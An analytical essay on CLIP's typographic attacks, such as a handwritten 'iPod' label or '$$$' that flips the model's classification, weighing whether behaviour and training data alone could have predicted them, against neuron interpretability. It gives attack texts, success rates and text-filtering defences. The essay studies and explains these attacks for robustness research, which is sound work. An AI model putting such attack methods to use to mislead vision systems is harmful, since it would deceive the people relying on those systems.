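# Could CLIP's typographic attacks have been predicted without looking at its neurons?

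## What CLIP is, and how a written label can mislead it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in January 2021. It turns images and text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and OpenAI trained it to match each image with its caption. It can then pick the description that best fits a picture from a list. In March 2021, OpenAI published a post on the model's inner workings that included an easy way to make it fail. Researchers put a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident of this wrong answer than it had been of the right one. OpenAI called this a typographic attack, in which someone adds written words to an image or an object and the model classifies it as whatever the words name.

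The attack became known through a study of CLIP's internal units. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described single units that respond to a concept in photographs, in drawings and as a written word, and called them multimodal neurons. Because these neurons react so strongly to text, the researchers tested whether handwriting alone could fool the model, and it did. But CLIP had learned from web images and their captions, and OpenAI's *CLIP*, the January post that introduced the model, had already listed optical character recognition (OCR, the reading of text in images) among its abilities. Could someone who had never looked at the neurons have made the same prediction?

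*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that many large vision-language models still use vision encoders trained the way CLIP was, and that irrelevant text in a picture still misleads these encoders. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark on which typographic attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

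### Two encoders and one training task

CLIP has an image encoder, $f$, and a text encoder, $g$. The text encoder is a Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. The image encoder is a ResNet (a standard convolutional network) in some versions of CLIP and a Vision Transformer in others. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly.

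The training data came from the internet. Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images, each with the text that went with it, and trained both encoders together on a single matching task. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs. The encoders turn every image $x_i$ and every caption $t_j$ into a vector, and the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

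$$s_{ij} = \frac{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|g(t_j)\|}$$

This gives an $N \times N$ grid, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training pushes the diagonal entries up and all the others down by minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when the model picks the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch, and the second is small when it picks the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The model learns $\tau$ during training, but Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. According to OpenAI's January post, the model must choose among 32,768 text snippets for each image.

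This objective is called contrastive because it scores a match only against the alternatives. Any feature of an image that helps to single out its caption lowers the loss, whether it is a shape, a colour, a place or a printed word, because the objective does not refer to objects specifically.

### From captions to classes

An ordinary image classifier can only choose among the classes of its training set. CLIP can take on a new set of classes with no further training, which is what "zero-shot classification" means. The user writes each class as a short caption, for instance "A photo of a {label}." with the class name in the gap, since the texts in the training data are seldom a single word. The text encoder turns the captions $t_1, \dots, t_K$ into vectors, and the probability of class $k$ for an image $x$ is

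$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

This last operation, the softmax, makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. CLIP's answer is the class with the highest probability.

CLIP has to divide all of its confidence among the captions on the list, however badly they fit, and the temperature magnifies small differences between their cosines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1/\tau = 100$ and that a bare apple has a cosine of 0.27 with the caption for Granny Smith and 0.24 with the caption for iPod. The odds are then $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1, for the apple. If a label raises the iPod cosine to 0.30 and leaves the other unchanged, the odds become about 20 to 1 for the iPod. With only those two classes on the list, a shift of 0.06 in one cosine has raised the probability of "iPod" from about 5%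 to about 95%. CLIP can therefore be very confident in a wrong answer while the image vector is still close to the caption for an apple.

The other common way to get a classifier out of CLIP is a linear probe. Here the researcher leaves the image encoder as it is, records its internal features $h(x)$ for a set of labelled images, and fits a simple linear classifier to them:

$$p(k \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}_k\,(w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k)$$

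The form is much the same as before, but the class weights $w_k$ now come from labelled examples, whereas in the zero-shot case the text encoder supplies them. A probe fits the task in hand more closely. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues report 76.2% accuracy for the best CLIP model used zero-shot and 85.4% with a linear probe. (OpenAI's January post adds that the probe did no better on average across seven other datasets meant to test robustness, so some of the gain is specific to ImageNet.)

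Goh and colleagues found that typographic attacks also work on linear probes, which don't use the text encoder. So the image encoder on its own must give a written word some of the same features as the thing it names. This means CLIP's mistake with the apple isn't just a match between the word "iPod" in the image and the same word in the caption.

### What a neuron is, and how to interpret one

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but worked mostly on a mid-sized one, RN50x4, whose image encoder is a ResNet-50 scaled up about four times. A ResNet passes an image through a stack of convolutional layers, each of which applies learned filters at every position. A "neuron" here is one filter in the last convolutional layer, and its activation is how strongly it responds. RN50x4 has about 2,560 of these neurons.

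These units lie close to the output without being the output. After the last convolutional layer, an attention layer pools the responses from different positions in the image into one vector, which then goes into the comparison with the text. Goh and colleagues approximate everything after the neurons by a single matrix $W$:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

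where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the neurons' activations and $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text vector. For a fixed caption, $W x_{\text{text}}$ assigns one weight to each neuron, and the weight indicates how far that neuron's firing counts for or against the caption. They concede that the approximation is "somewhat extreme", and for a set of emotion words they checked it directly. They fed in a blank image, artificially raised the neuron with the largest weight, and confirmed that the score for the word went up.

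Interpreting a neuron involves claims about what it responds to and how it contributes to the model's output. Most of the study's methods address the first kind of claim, and neuron 244 of RN50x4, the "Spider-Man neuron", illustrates how they work.

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across neuron 244 this way. Its top images include photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings and spider-themed icons. The method can only find what is in the collection, and a person has to decide what the images have in common.

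Feature visualisation doesn't need a collection of images. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the image activates the neuron strongly. If the neuron responds to several kinds of thing, the result tends to be a jumble of all of them or a picture of just one. Goh and colleagues therefore added a term that steers the process towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text, so that they could study the neuron's responses one at a time.

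Goh and colleagues also rendered English words as plain images and ranked the words by how strongly each activated a given neuron. Neuron 244 responds to the word "spider", among others. This response to text distinguishes it from the neurons researchers had found in earlier vision models. They contrast it with neuron 483 of Inception v1, an older image classifier, which responds to people's faces but does not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

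The name "Spider-Man neuron" is shorthand, since the neuron also responds to heroes and villains from several decades of Spider-Man comics and films. The top-ranked images show only what activates a neuron most strongly, not what activates it moderately or inhibits it. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues therefore sampled images from the whole range of activation and had a person sort them into categories without knowing how strongly the neuron had fired for each. They also examined a sample of 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not yet make sense of the other 6%.

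Such a neuron could be used in an attack. If neuron 244 fires for the written word "spider", and its firing raises the score of the class "spider", then writing "spider" on another object should move the model towards that class. For the attack to succeed, the word's effect must also be strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. Those two conditions don't establish that, and neither does a list of the images and words that activate the neuron.

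### Three questions about credit

When people count the typographic attack as a success for neuron interpretation, they may have any of three questions in mind.

To tell whether researchers in fact predicted the attack from CLIP's neurons, we need to know who noticed what, and in what order. *Not What You Asked For* credits Goh and colleagues with the first description of the attack, as is usual, but they could have described it first without deriving it from the neurons they were studying. Gizmodo blurred the question further by presenting the attack as a side effect of multimodal neurons. That is a claim about the attack's cause, and it leaves open how anyone came to expect it.

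Whether the attacks could have been predicted without looking at CLIP's neurons depends on what a competent person could have worked out from the information available before March 2021. The record of what happened is not enough to answer this. The main danger is hindsight, because anyone who has seen the apple will find it hard to believe that the result was ever in doubt.

The attack's success supports the interpretation to the extent that success was more likely if the interpretation is right than if it is wrong.

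How the team found the attack is a separate question from whether the attack supports their interpretation of the neurons. Suppose the team did reason from neurons to the attack, but anyone who knew about the captions would have expected it anyway. Then the neurons deserve credit for the discovery, but the attack's success does little to confirm what the team said about them, since it would probably have succeeded whatever the units were like. If somebody had instead found the attack by playing with a marker pen, it could still support the interpretation, provided the interpretation implied something about which words would work that no rival account did.

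A behaviour-only forecast is a prediction made from a model's inputs and outputs and knowledge of its training, without inspecting its internal units. To make one for CLIP, the forecaster may give it any image or text and record the result. They may also know the training objective, where the data came from and the general design of the network, and use published test results, including those on reading text. They may not look at which images activate a unit, optimise an image to excite it, read the weight that connects it to a class, or change its activation to see what happens.

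Linear probes are a borderline case because they take the model's internal features as input. But one can train a probe and record its accuracy without examining any individual neuron. The accuracy describes what the features can do as a whole, so it makes sense to let the forecaster use it.

CLIP's encoder returns a vector to anyone who runs it, so comparing these vectors is a way of studying the model's behaviour, even though it may look like a study of its representations. With an ordinary classifier, an outsider sees a list of class probabilities and would have to look inside the network to compare two images as vectors. Goh and colleagues rendered words as images, compared the activations of internal units, and found that the neighbours of "xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Console". Anyone could try the same comparison using only the output vectors.

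A forecaster may also check whether CLIP places a picture of the word "spider" near a photograph of a spider. They may not put the word on a picture of a dog and look at CLIP's answer, because that is running the attack, and there would be nothing left to forecast. Trying out words on images is still a behavioural method of finding attacks, and Goh and colleagues used it. For their automated tests on ImageNet pictures, they searched the class names for short ones that worked as attack texts, and "iPod" was one of those they found.

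## The case that the attack was foreseeable from behaviour and training data

In early 2021, someone who knew only how OpenAI had trained CLIP and how it behaved could have argued as follows.

1. Captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the picture.
2. A model that learns to match pictures with captions can therefore lower its loss by learning to read.
3. CLIP does read, as OpenAI's own tests showed.
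4. In zero-shot classification, the user supplies the classes as written words.
5. So writing the name of a class on an object should pull the image's vector towards that class.

The conclusion gives only the direction of the effect. For the attack to succeed, the pull also has to be big enough. Let $x$ be the bare apple, $x'$ the apple with its label, and $m$ the lead that the right class has before anyone adds the label:

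$$m = \cos\big(f(x), g(t_{\text{apple}})\big) - \cos\big(f(x), g(t_{\text{iPod}})\big)$$

If the label reduces this lead by $\delta$, CLIP answers "iPod" when $\delta > m$. The argument supports $\delta > 0$, but a cautious forecaster would have hesitated to conclude that $\delta > m$.

### How often captions repeat the words in a picture

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes how OpenAI gathered CLIP's training images, though it doesn't report how much text appears in them. Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, the titles of its more popular articles, and all the entries of WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so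 the ImageNet class names were among the queries, and "iPod" very probably was too, because the product was so famous. A forecaster could therefore tell that the class names were common in the captions. Everyday experience showed that they were also common in the pictures, since the web is full of book covers, posters, packaging and memes.

Two years later, *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) ran a text-reading model over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, and compared the words the model found with the captions. The model found text in 54.6% of the images, and a third of all images shared at least one word with their caption. About 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% after allowing for the model's misspellings.

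Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 46.7% of them the picture matched the caption and contained no text, and in another 9.8% it matched but also contained unrelated text, such as the name of a website. Both the picture and its text matched the caption in 19.1%. In 20.7% the text was the only thing that matched, and many of these were book covers. (The remaining 3.7% didn't match at all.)

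The LAION figures may overstate how often captions match text in the images, because LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the pairs. They discarded pairs with a similarity score below about 0.28. If CLIP gives higher scores to pairs whose text matches, the filter kept too many of them. CC12M provides a cleaner check because its creators selected pairs by fixed rules, without CLIP. Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of the images in this smaller collection, and 6% of its caption words appeared in the images (17% with looser matching). This overlap is much lower than in LAION, but if 37% of the images in a set of 400 million pairs contained text, that would still be nearly 150 million images.

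These studies show that the claim about captions is true of collections like CLIP's, but they didn't examine OpenAI's 400 million pairs and can't show that anyone knew this in 2021. A forecaster could still have inferred it from CLIP's abilities. OpenAI trained CLIP from scratch on images and captions, with no separate OCR system, so if CLIP could read, its training data must have included many pairs in which reading helped.

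### Why matching rewards reading

Suppose a training batch of 32,768 pairs includes 300 book covers (an invented number), each captioned with its title and author. A model that recognises books but can't read can only narrow the caption down to 300 candidates. It can give the right one a probability of at most 1/300, so its loss on each of these images is at least $\ln 300 \approx 5.7$. A model that can tell the titles apart can bring this loss close to zero.

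CLIP doesn't have to read well to pick the right title out of 300, because one distinctive word is usually enough. Radford and colleagues dropped the harder task of predicting a caption's exact words because matching whole captions was far more efficient. The training therefore rewards roughly recognising words long before it rewards transcribing them accurately.

The kind of reading it rewards matters as well. The loss falls only when the image's vector moves closer to the vector of a caption that contains the word, and this is the movement that a typographic attack needs. (Whether a model could learn to read without becoming easy to mislead is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

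Some training experiments suggest that CLIP learns to read from images that contain text. Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B and tested how closely each matched an image showing only a word to the word itself. Models trained only on images with text did best on this test but were bad at recognising objects. A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million pairs reached 12.9% on ImageNet when its training images contained text and 40.9% when they didn't. However, raising the share of caption words that appeared in the image did not keep improving the models' reading, which Lin and colleagues attribute to shorter captions in the subsets where that share was higher.

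They also tested models trained on unfiltered web data from DataComp, a benchmark for methods of selecting training data. Nobody had filtered this data with CLIP, so it avoids the circularity in LAION. One of these models had an accuracy of only 17.6% on ImageNet, yet the average similarity between its vectors for a pictured word and for the same word as text was 0.268. The figure was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.163 for a model that Lin and colleagues trained on images without detected text. Similarities from different models aren't strictly comparable, but models seem to learn to spot words early and easily.

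### What OpenAI had reported about CLIP's reading

OpenAI's January post gave OCR as an example of an exciting behaviour that "does not occur in standard ImageNet models". Radford and colleagues reported five tests of it in an appendix. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, SVHN of house numbers from street photographs, and IIIT5K of single words cropped from photographs. The other two tests require some understanding of meaning. In Hateful Memes, the model must judge whether a meme is hateful, and in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. SST-2 is normally a test for language models, so the researchers rendered its sentences as images of black letters on white.

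The figures people usually quote from this appendix are for OpenAI's best CLIP model, a large Vision Transformer called ViT-L/14@336px. Radford and colleagues report scores in separate tables for the smaller RN50x4, the main subject of the neuron study, on three of the five tests.

| Test | Best CLIP, zero-shot | Best CLIP, linear probe | RN50x4, zero-shot | RN50x4, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
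| MNIST | 88.4 | 99.2 | 75.2 | 98.5 |
| SVHN | 51.0 | – | – | – |
| IIIT5K | 90.0 | – | – | – |
| Hateful Memes | 63.3 | 77.3 | 58.3 | 68.0 |
| SST-2, as images | 67.9 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 76.6 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for Hateful Memes, which uses the area under the ROC curve. This measures how well the model ranks hateful memes above harmless ones, and guessing scores 50.

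RN50x4 is weaker than the best CLIP model on every test for which there is a figure, and much weaker at naming handwritten digits zero-shot. On SST-2 the gap is small. A linear probe on RN50x4's features classifies 76.6% of the rendered sentences correctly, compared with 80.5% for the best CLIP model. The best of 56 other vision models got 59.0%, and guessing would get about 50%. The best CLIP model's score matches that of a simple language model that receives the text directly and averages its word vectors. So both CLIP models extract some of the meaning of written words, as well as their letters.

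IIIT5K is the benchmark most similar to a typographic attack, except that an attack image also contains an object, such as an apple. The test is ordinary zero-shot classification in which the image is a photographed word and the classes are 1,000 candidate words. The best CLIP model chose correctly 90% of the time, which was already evidence that a word in a picture can pull the image's vector towards that word's text vector, strongly enough for it to score higher than the other 999 candidates.

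The attack also uses different captions from the reading tests. Radford and colleagues found that putting the word in quotation marks helped in those tests, but the usual caption for an object has no quotation marks. A forecaster would have had to assume that the printed word "iPod" also makes an image match "A photo of an iPod" more closely. They could easily have checked this with a plain picture of the word, without running the attack.

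The same argument implies that the attack should fail on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Radford and colleagues note that most image datasets label their classes with numbers and keep the names in a separate file, so nothing in an ordinary classifier's training labels connects the letters "iPod" with the class for iPods. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI described the vulnerability as peculiar to CLIP and traced it to training on text and images together, which is the explanation that someone forecasting from behaviour alone would have given.

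### What happens when the training images contain no text

If CLIP is vulnerable because its training rewarded reading, a model that trains on images without text should be much harder to fool. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this at Apple in *Less is More*. They had 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, mostly from a private collection, and a text detector found writing in about 40% of the images. They trained several versions of CLIP with the same number of steps and batch size, varying only the data. One version used all the pairs, and another used a random 0.7 billion of them. For a third, they blurred the text in the images until a person could not read it. The last version used only the 0.7 billion pairs in which the detector had found no text.

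ImageNet-Atr tests the models on the 50,000 ImageNet evaluation images, each with a wrong class name added at a random position. The wrong name was that of the class most easily confused with the right one, judged mainly by the mistakes that one of OpenAI's CLIP models made on a sample of the images.

| Model and training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, all 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7 | 35.7 | 32.9 |
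| ViT-B/16, random 0.7 billion | 68.2 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16, text blurred | 68.3 | 45.8 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/16, images with text removed | 70.8 | 68.8 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14, random 0.7 billion | 75.1 | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| ViT-L/14, images with text removed | 76.3 | 74.6 | 1.7 |

Adding text to the images cuts the ordinary models' accuracy by about half, but lowers accuracy by about two points for models trained on images without text. The comparison with a random sample of 0.7 billion pairs rules out the smaller dataset as the explanation. The larger ViT-L/14 is no more resistant than ViT-B/16 unless it is also trained on images without text.

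Blurring helped much less than filtering, which is a little surprising. This may be because detectors miss some of the text. If a detector finds one word on a poster but misses three others, filtering removes the whole image, while blurring leaves three readable words that may well be in the caption.

These figures are accuracies, not attack success rates, so any wrong answer lowers them, whether or not it matches the text added to the image. Some of the loss could also come from letters covering part of the object, but the filtered models lost only two points, which suggests that this effect is small. With those reservations, the experiment is good evidence that text in the training images causes the vulnerability. It is stronger evidence than the counts of caption words because the weakness almost disappeared when Cao and colleagues changed the data.

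### What earlier models had shown about incidental cues

By 2020 researchers had many examples of image models that relied on unintended cues. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that had learned to recognise horses partly from one source's copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in its training set. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

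The car with the tag is much the same experiment as the apple with the label. The classifier couldn't read, and the tag was just a pattern that happened to go with horses in one dataset. CLIP had a better reason to rely on writing, because words in an image help to predict captions of every kind. (Lapuschkin's team found the tag with heat maps that trace a decision back to the pixels behind it, so this piece of background knowledge came from an interpretability method. By 2021 it was public, and a behaviour-only forecaster was free to use it.)

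Robert Geirhos and colleagues had shown ImageNet models pictures in which outline and surface texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and the models mostly went by the texture. OpenAI's January post cites this study among its evidence that models that do well on benchmarks can fail stress tests. In 2020 Geirhos and others named this kind of behaviour "shortcut learning", in which a model learns a rule that works on data like its training set but fails when conditions change.

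This literature gave forecasters a general reason to expect that a model would use any cue that predicts the answer, and might follow it even when it conflicts with the object. Reading printed words fits this pattern well.

But OpenAI's January post could have led a reader to think that CLIP was less prone to shortcuts than its predecessors. The post suggests that earlier models "cheat" by optimising for a benchmark, and reports that zero-shot CLIP narrowed the gap between benchmark and robust performance by up to 75%. The tests behind that figure used sketches, unusual viewpoints and other changes of style or setting. None put a misleading word in the picture, so they gave little reason to expect that CLIP would resist one.

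### Patchy reading and the size of the effect

The weakest point in the case for foresight is that CLIP did not read very well. Radford and colleagues called its OCR performance "highly variable", and OpenAI called the zero-shot results "mixed" in a footnote to its January post. On MNIST, even the best CLIP model did worse zero-shot than a simple baseline, logistic regression on raw pixels, which gets 92.5%. On SVHN it got about half of the house numbers right and had trouble with repeated characters and blurry images. The label on the apple was handwritten, and the only handwriting in OpenAI's tests was MNIST, where RN50x4 scored 75.2%. In February 2021, it would have been reasonable to doubt that a handwritten "iPod" would fool CLIP.

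This objection has several weaknesses. CLIP scored poorly on numbers, but class names are words, and it did better on words, both in photographs and as clean rendered text. Its trouble with MNIST also seems to lie less in seeing the digits than in matching them to their names, since a linear probe on RN50x4's features gets 98.5%. This only partly answers the objection, because a zero-shot attack depends on that match. Blurred or awkward items also lower a model's score on a reading test, while an attacker can choose a short word, write it large and try another if it fails. To predict that somebody could fool CLIP with a written label, it was enough to believe that some words on some objects would work. How often they would work is much harder to predict, and the reading scores don't settle it.

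None of the five tests set a word against a conflicting object, which is the more serious gap. The IIIT5K images show little besides a cropped word, and the SST-2 images contain only text. Hateful Memes combines words with pictures, but the task is to judge what they mean together. OpenAI's published results therefore gave no direct way to compare $\delta$ with $m$.

A forecaster could have estimated $\delta$ from CLIP's outputs, since OpenAI released the code and model weights. Lin and colleagues later made a measurement of this kind using OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They took LAION images in which some of the caption's words were visible, and compared the similarity between image and caption after painting out those words with the similarity after painting out random patches. The average similarity was 0.334 with random patches removed and 0.299 with the words removed, a difference of 0.035. With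 CLIP's multiplier at its cap of 100, this changes the odds between two captions by a factor of about $e^{3.5}$, or 33. An effect of this size would be just enough to overturn the apple's lead of 0.03 in the first section's invented example.

That figure probably overstates the attack's strength. LAION's creators had already selected the pairs for high CLIP scores, and a caption may share several words with its picture, where an attacker often adds only one. But Lin and colleagues found that even small text could dominate the score, so a label wouldn't need to cover the apple. An effect about as large as a typical lead would change the answer for many images but not for many others. Results on ImageNet-Atr roughly fit this pattern. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 68.4% to 31.7%, although the added words named classes that the model already tended to confuse with the right ones,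 which made $m$ smaller than usual.

OpenAI's March post says that the attacks exploit the model's "ability to read text robustly". The January results did not show that CLIP's reading was robust. From those results, a careful forecaster could have been close to certain that writing a class name on an image would raise its score for that class, and fairly confident that clear printed words would sometimes change CLIP's answer. The forecaster could have given perhaps somewhat better than even odds that a handwritten label on a real apple would change the answer too.

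## The case for crediting the neuron study

A forecaster who knew only CLIP's behaviour and training could predict which way a written word would shift the model's output, but had little evidence about how large the shift would be. The neuron study provided some, because it found units that can respond more strongly to a written word than to a photograph. Goh and colleagues describe a "mental illness" neuron that fires for images containing words such as "depression" and "anxiety", and more weakly for sad or stressed faces and for pictures of drugs. One of the three Africa neurons in RN50x4 fires most strongly for flags and country names, while its medium activations seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of people in the picture.

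The study's argument for trying the attack starts from this kind of observation. Neurons close to CLIP's output react strongly to words, so handwriting alone might change the answer, without the computed pixel patterns that most attacks on image models rely on. To test this, Goh and colleagues put wrong labels on several common objects and checked which ImageNet class the model chose. The labels often changed its answer. (The order in which an article presents its ideas need not be the order in which its authors had them.)

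This argument partly answers the doubts about CLIP's patchy reading. If a late neuron fires for the word "spider", the network has already read the word well enough to connect it with spiders, whatever its score on house numbers. But the researchers used clean printed words on plain backgrounds when they ranked words by how strongly each one excited a neuron. The same neuron may fire less for a word scrawled on an apple, and other neurons are also firing for the apple.

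### The finance neuron, from "$$$" to "piggy bank"

OpenAI's March post gives the clearest example of deriving an attack from a neuron. Neuron 1330 of RN50x4, which the researchers call the finance neuron, responds to images of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Goh and colleagues report that it also responds to the words "price" and "cheap".

The researchers next used a sparse linear probe to find out what the neuron contributes to the classification. The probe was limited to a few neurons per class, three on average, so a person could read every weight. Neurons that respond to birds, for example, count in favour of bald eagle, magpie and other bird classes. The probe is a poor classifier, with the right class among its top five answers only 56.4% of the time, but Goh and colleagues were surprised that so few neurons could classify images at all. OpenAI writes that activating the finance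 neuron can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank, which implies that the neuron counts in favour of "piggy bank".

The last step is to write "$$$" on an unrelated picture. VICE's *Ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* describes OpenAI's examples, in which dollar signs covered a poodle, a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling. CLIP classified all four as piggy banks.

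The linear probe makes it possible to write down what the neuron contributes. When someone adds text to the picture of the poodle, the score of "piggy bank" gains on the score of "poodle" by

$$\Delta = \sum_n \left(w_{\text{piggy},n} - w_{\text{poodle},n}\right)\Delta h_n$$

where $\Delta h_n$ is the change in neuron $n$'s activation and the two $w$ terms are the weights that the classes give to that neuron. The answer changes from poodle to piggy bank if $\Delta$ is larger than the poodle's original lead. Knowing what neuron 1330 responds to, and that its weight favours "piggy bank", gives a reason to expect one positive term in this sum. The other terms could help or hinder. The dollar signs cover part of the dog, which may weaken the neurons that respond to dogs, and they may excite other neurons that respond to money or to lettering.

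The poodle experiment doesn't separate these effects. OpenAI's phrase "forcing the finance neuron to fire" seems to mean writing dollar signs on the picture, since the same passage of the post describes using images of text to control the neurons' excitations. A sharper test would leave "$$$" in the picture but hold the finance neuron, number 1330, at its value for the clean picture. If the answer went back to "poodle", the attack would have been working through that neuron. Goh and colleagues' direct check was for emotion words, on a blank image.

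The study's large test also used a fuller classifier than the sparse probe, which has three neurons per class. It classified 74.2% of the clean images correctly, which the sparse probe could not have done. A fuller classifier can draw on many more neurons for each class, so each neuron probably has less influence on the result.

Later work on the same type of model shows how much a single weight leaves out. The attention layer that follows the neurons has several "heads", each of which pools the neurons' responses differently. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) followed each neuron's contribution through each head separately in RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. They tested whether a neuron always pushes the output in the same direction. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9% when they replaced each neuron's contribution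 with its best single direction, but stayed at 70.7% when they did this separately for each pair of a neuron and a head.

So a neuron can push the output in somewhat different directions depending on which heads pass on its response. Bu and Gandelsman give the example of a neuron that responds to butterflies in general, while its path through one of the heads responds especially to butterfly patterns on clothing. The finance neuron may have similar branches, and we couldn't tell from a label such as "finance" which of them the dollar signs activate. Even so, the single-direction version kept most of the accuracy, which suggests that one weight per neuron is a rough but usable approximation.

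Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different. A label based on a neuron's top images and words may therefore misdescribe most of what the neuron does in ordinary use. Such a label could still be good enough to suggest an attack, because an attacker only needs some text that drives the neuron into its highest range.

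### How often the attacks worked

The labelled objects and the poodle show that the attack can work. To measure how often it works, Goh and colleagues wrote each attack text in the same font at the same eight arbitrarily chosen places on 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. The text therefore sometimes covered the object and sometimes the background. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the model's top answer, and they did not count images that the model had already put in that class.

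The attack texts in the neuron study came from two sources. Three came from looking through the neurons for units that seemed sensitive to particular kinds of text. These were "trash" for the class waste container, "meow" for Siamese cat and "$$$" for piggy bank. The others, "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library", came from a brute-force search through the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks on their own. The rates below are for linear probes and include all three texts from the neurons and one from the search.

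| Target class | Attack text | How they found it | Pixels changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | search | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These effects are all large. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that was merely confused by the lettering would seldom choose the one the attacker wanted. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error on each rate is at most about three percentage points, so chance in the choice of images can't explain the differences between the words. But "$$$" failed on almost two thirds of the images, which the poodle and chainsaw examples would not suggest.

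One of the study's examples shows how strong the pull can be. For a picture of a chihuahua, the model gave chihuahua a probability of 17.5% and ranked other dogs next. Pizza was not among the nine classes shown, the last of which had 1.9%, so its probability was presumably lower than that. With "pizza" written on the picture eight times, the model gave pizza 83.7% and chihuahua 1.5%. The odds of pizza against chihuahua had therefore risen by a factor of at least 500. The factor was about 33 in the estimate based on Lin and colleagues' measurements, where the change was removing a caption's words from its picture. The researchers chose which example to show, and this one had eight copies of the word, so 500 can't be taken as the typical effect.

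Other classes rose along with pizza. The new list included pretzel (2%), broccoli (1.2%), hot dog (0.6%) and spatula (0.4%), none of which had been on the list for the clean picture. In a similar example, "iPod" written on a meerkat gave iPod 95.5% and put remote control on the list with 0.4%. We would expect this if the written word excites neurons that respond to a whole topic, as Goh and colleagues think it does. They compare these neurons to the topic features found in language models. But someone who had never examined a neuron could have noticed these side effects in the model's output.

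### Words from the neurons against words from the search

Studying the neurons led the researchers to attack text outside the list of class names. "Meow" and "$$$" often worked, and neither is the name of an ImageNet class, so a search through the class names could not have found them.

The search also did well without using the neurons. "Shark" beat two of the three texts that came from the neurons. The study reports a best attack success rate of 97%, with around 7% of the pixels changed. No text from the neurons reached that rate on the linear probes, so one of the class names probably did, unless the 97% comes from a zero-shot test.

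Days after OpenAI's March post, Stanislav Fort, who was outside OpenAI, tested the attack using only class names and CLIP's answers. For *Pixels still beat text*, he wrote the names of ten classes by hand and pasted them onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A wrong label typically changed CLIP's answer to the class on the label. A right label raised its accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures from 87.37% to 100%, which means the labels corrected all 1,263 of CLIP's errors. Those were easier cases than the apple, because the picture and the label both matched the right class and there were only ten classes to choose from. Fort called the attack "in retrospect predictable (alas!)", but he had already read OpenAI's post, so his remark isn't evidence that anyone had predicted it.

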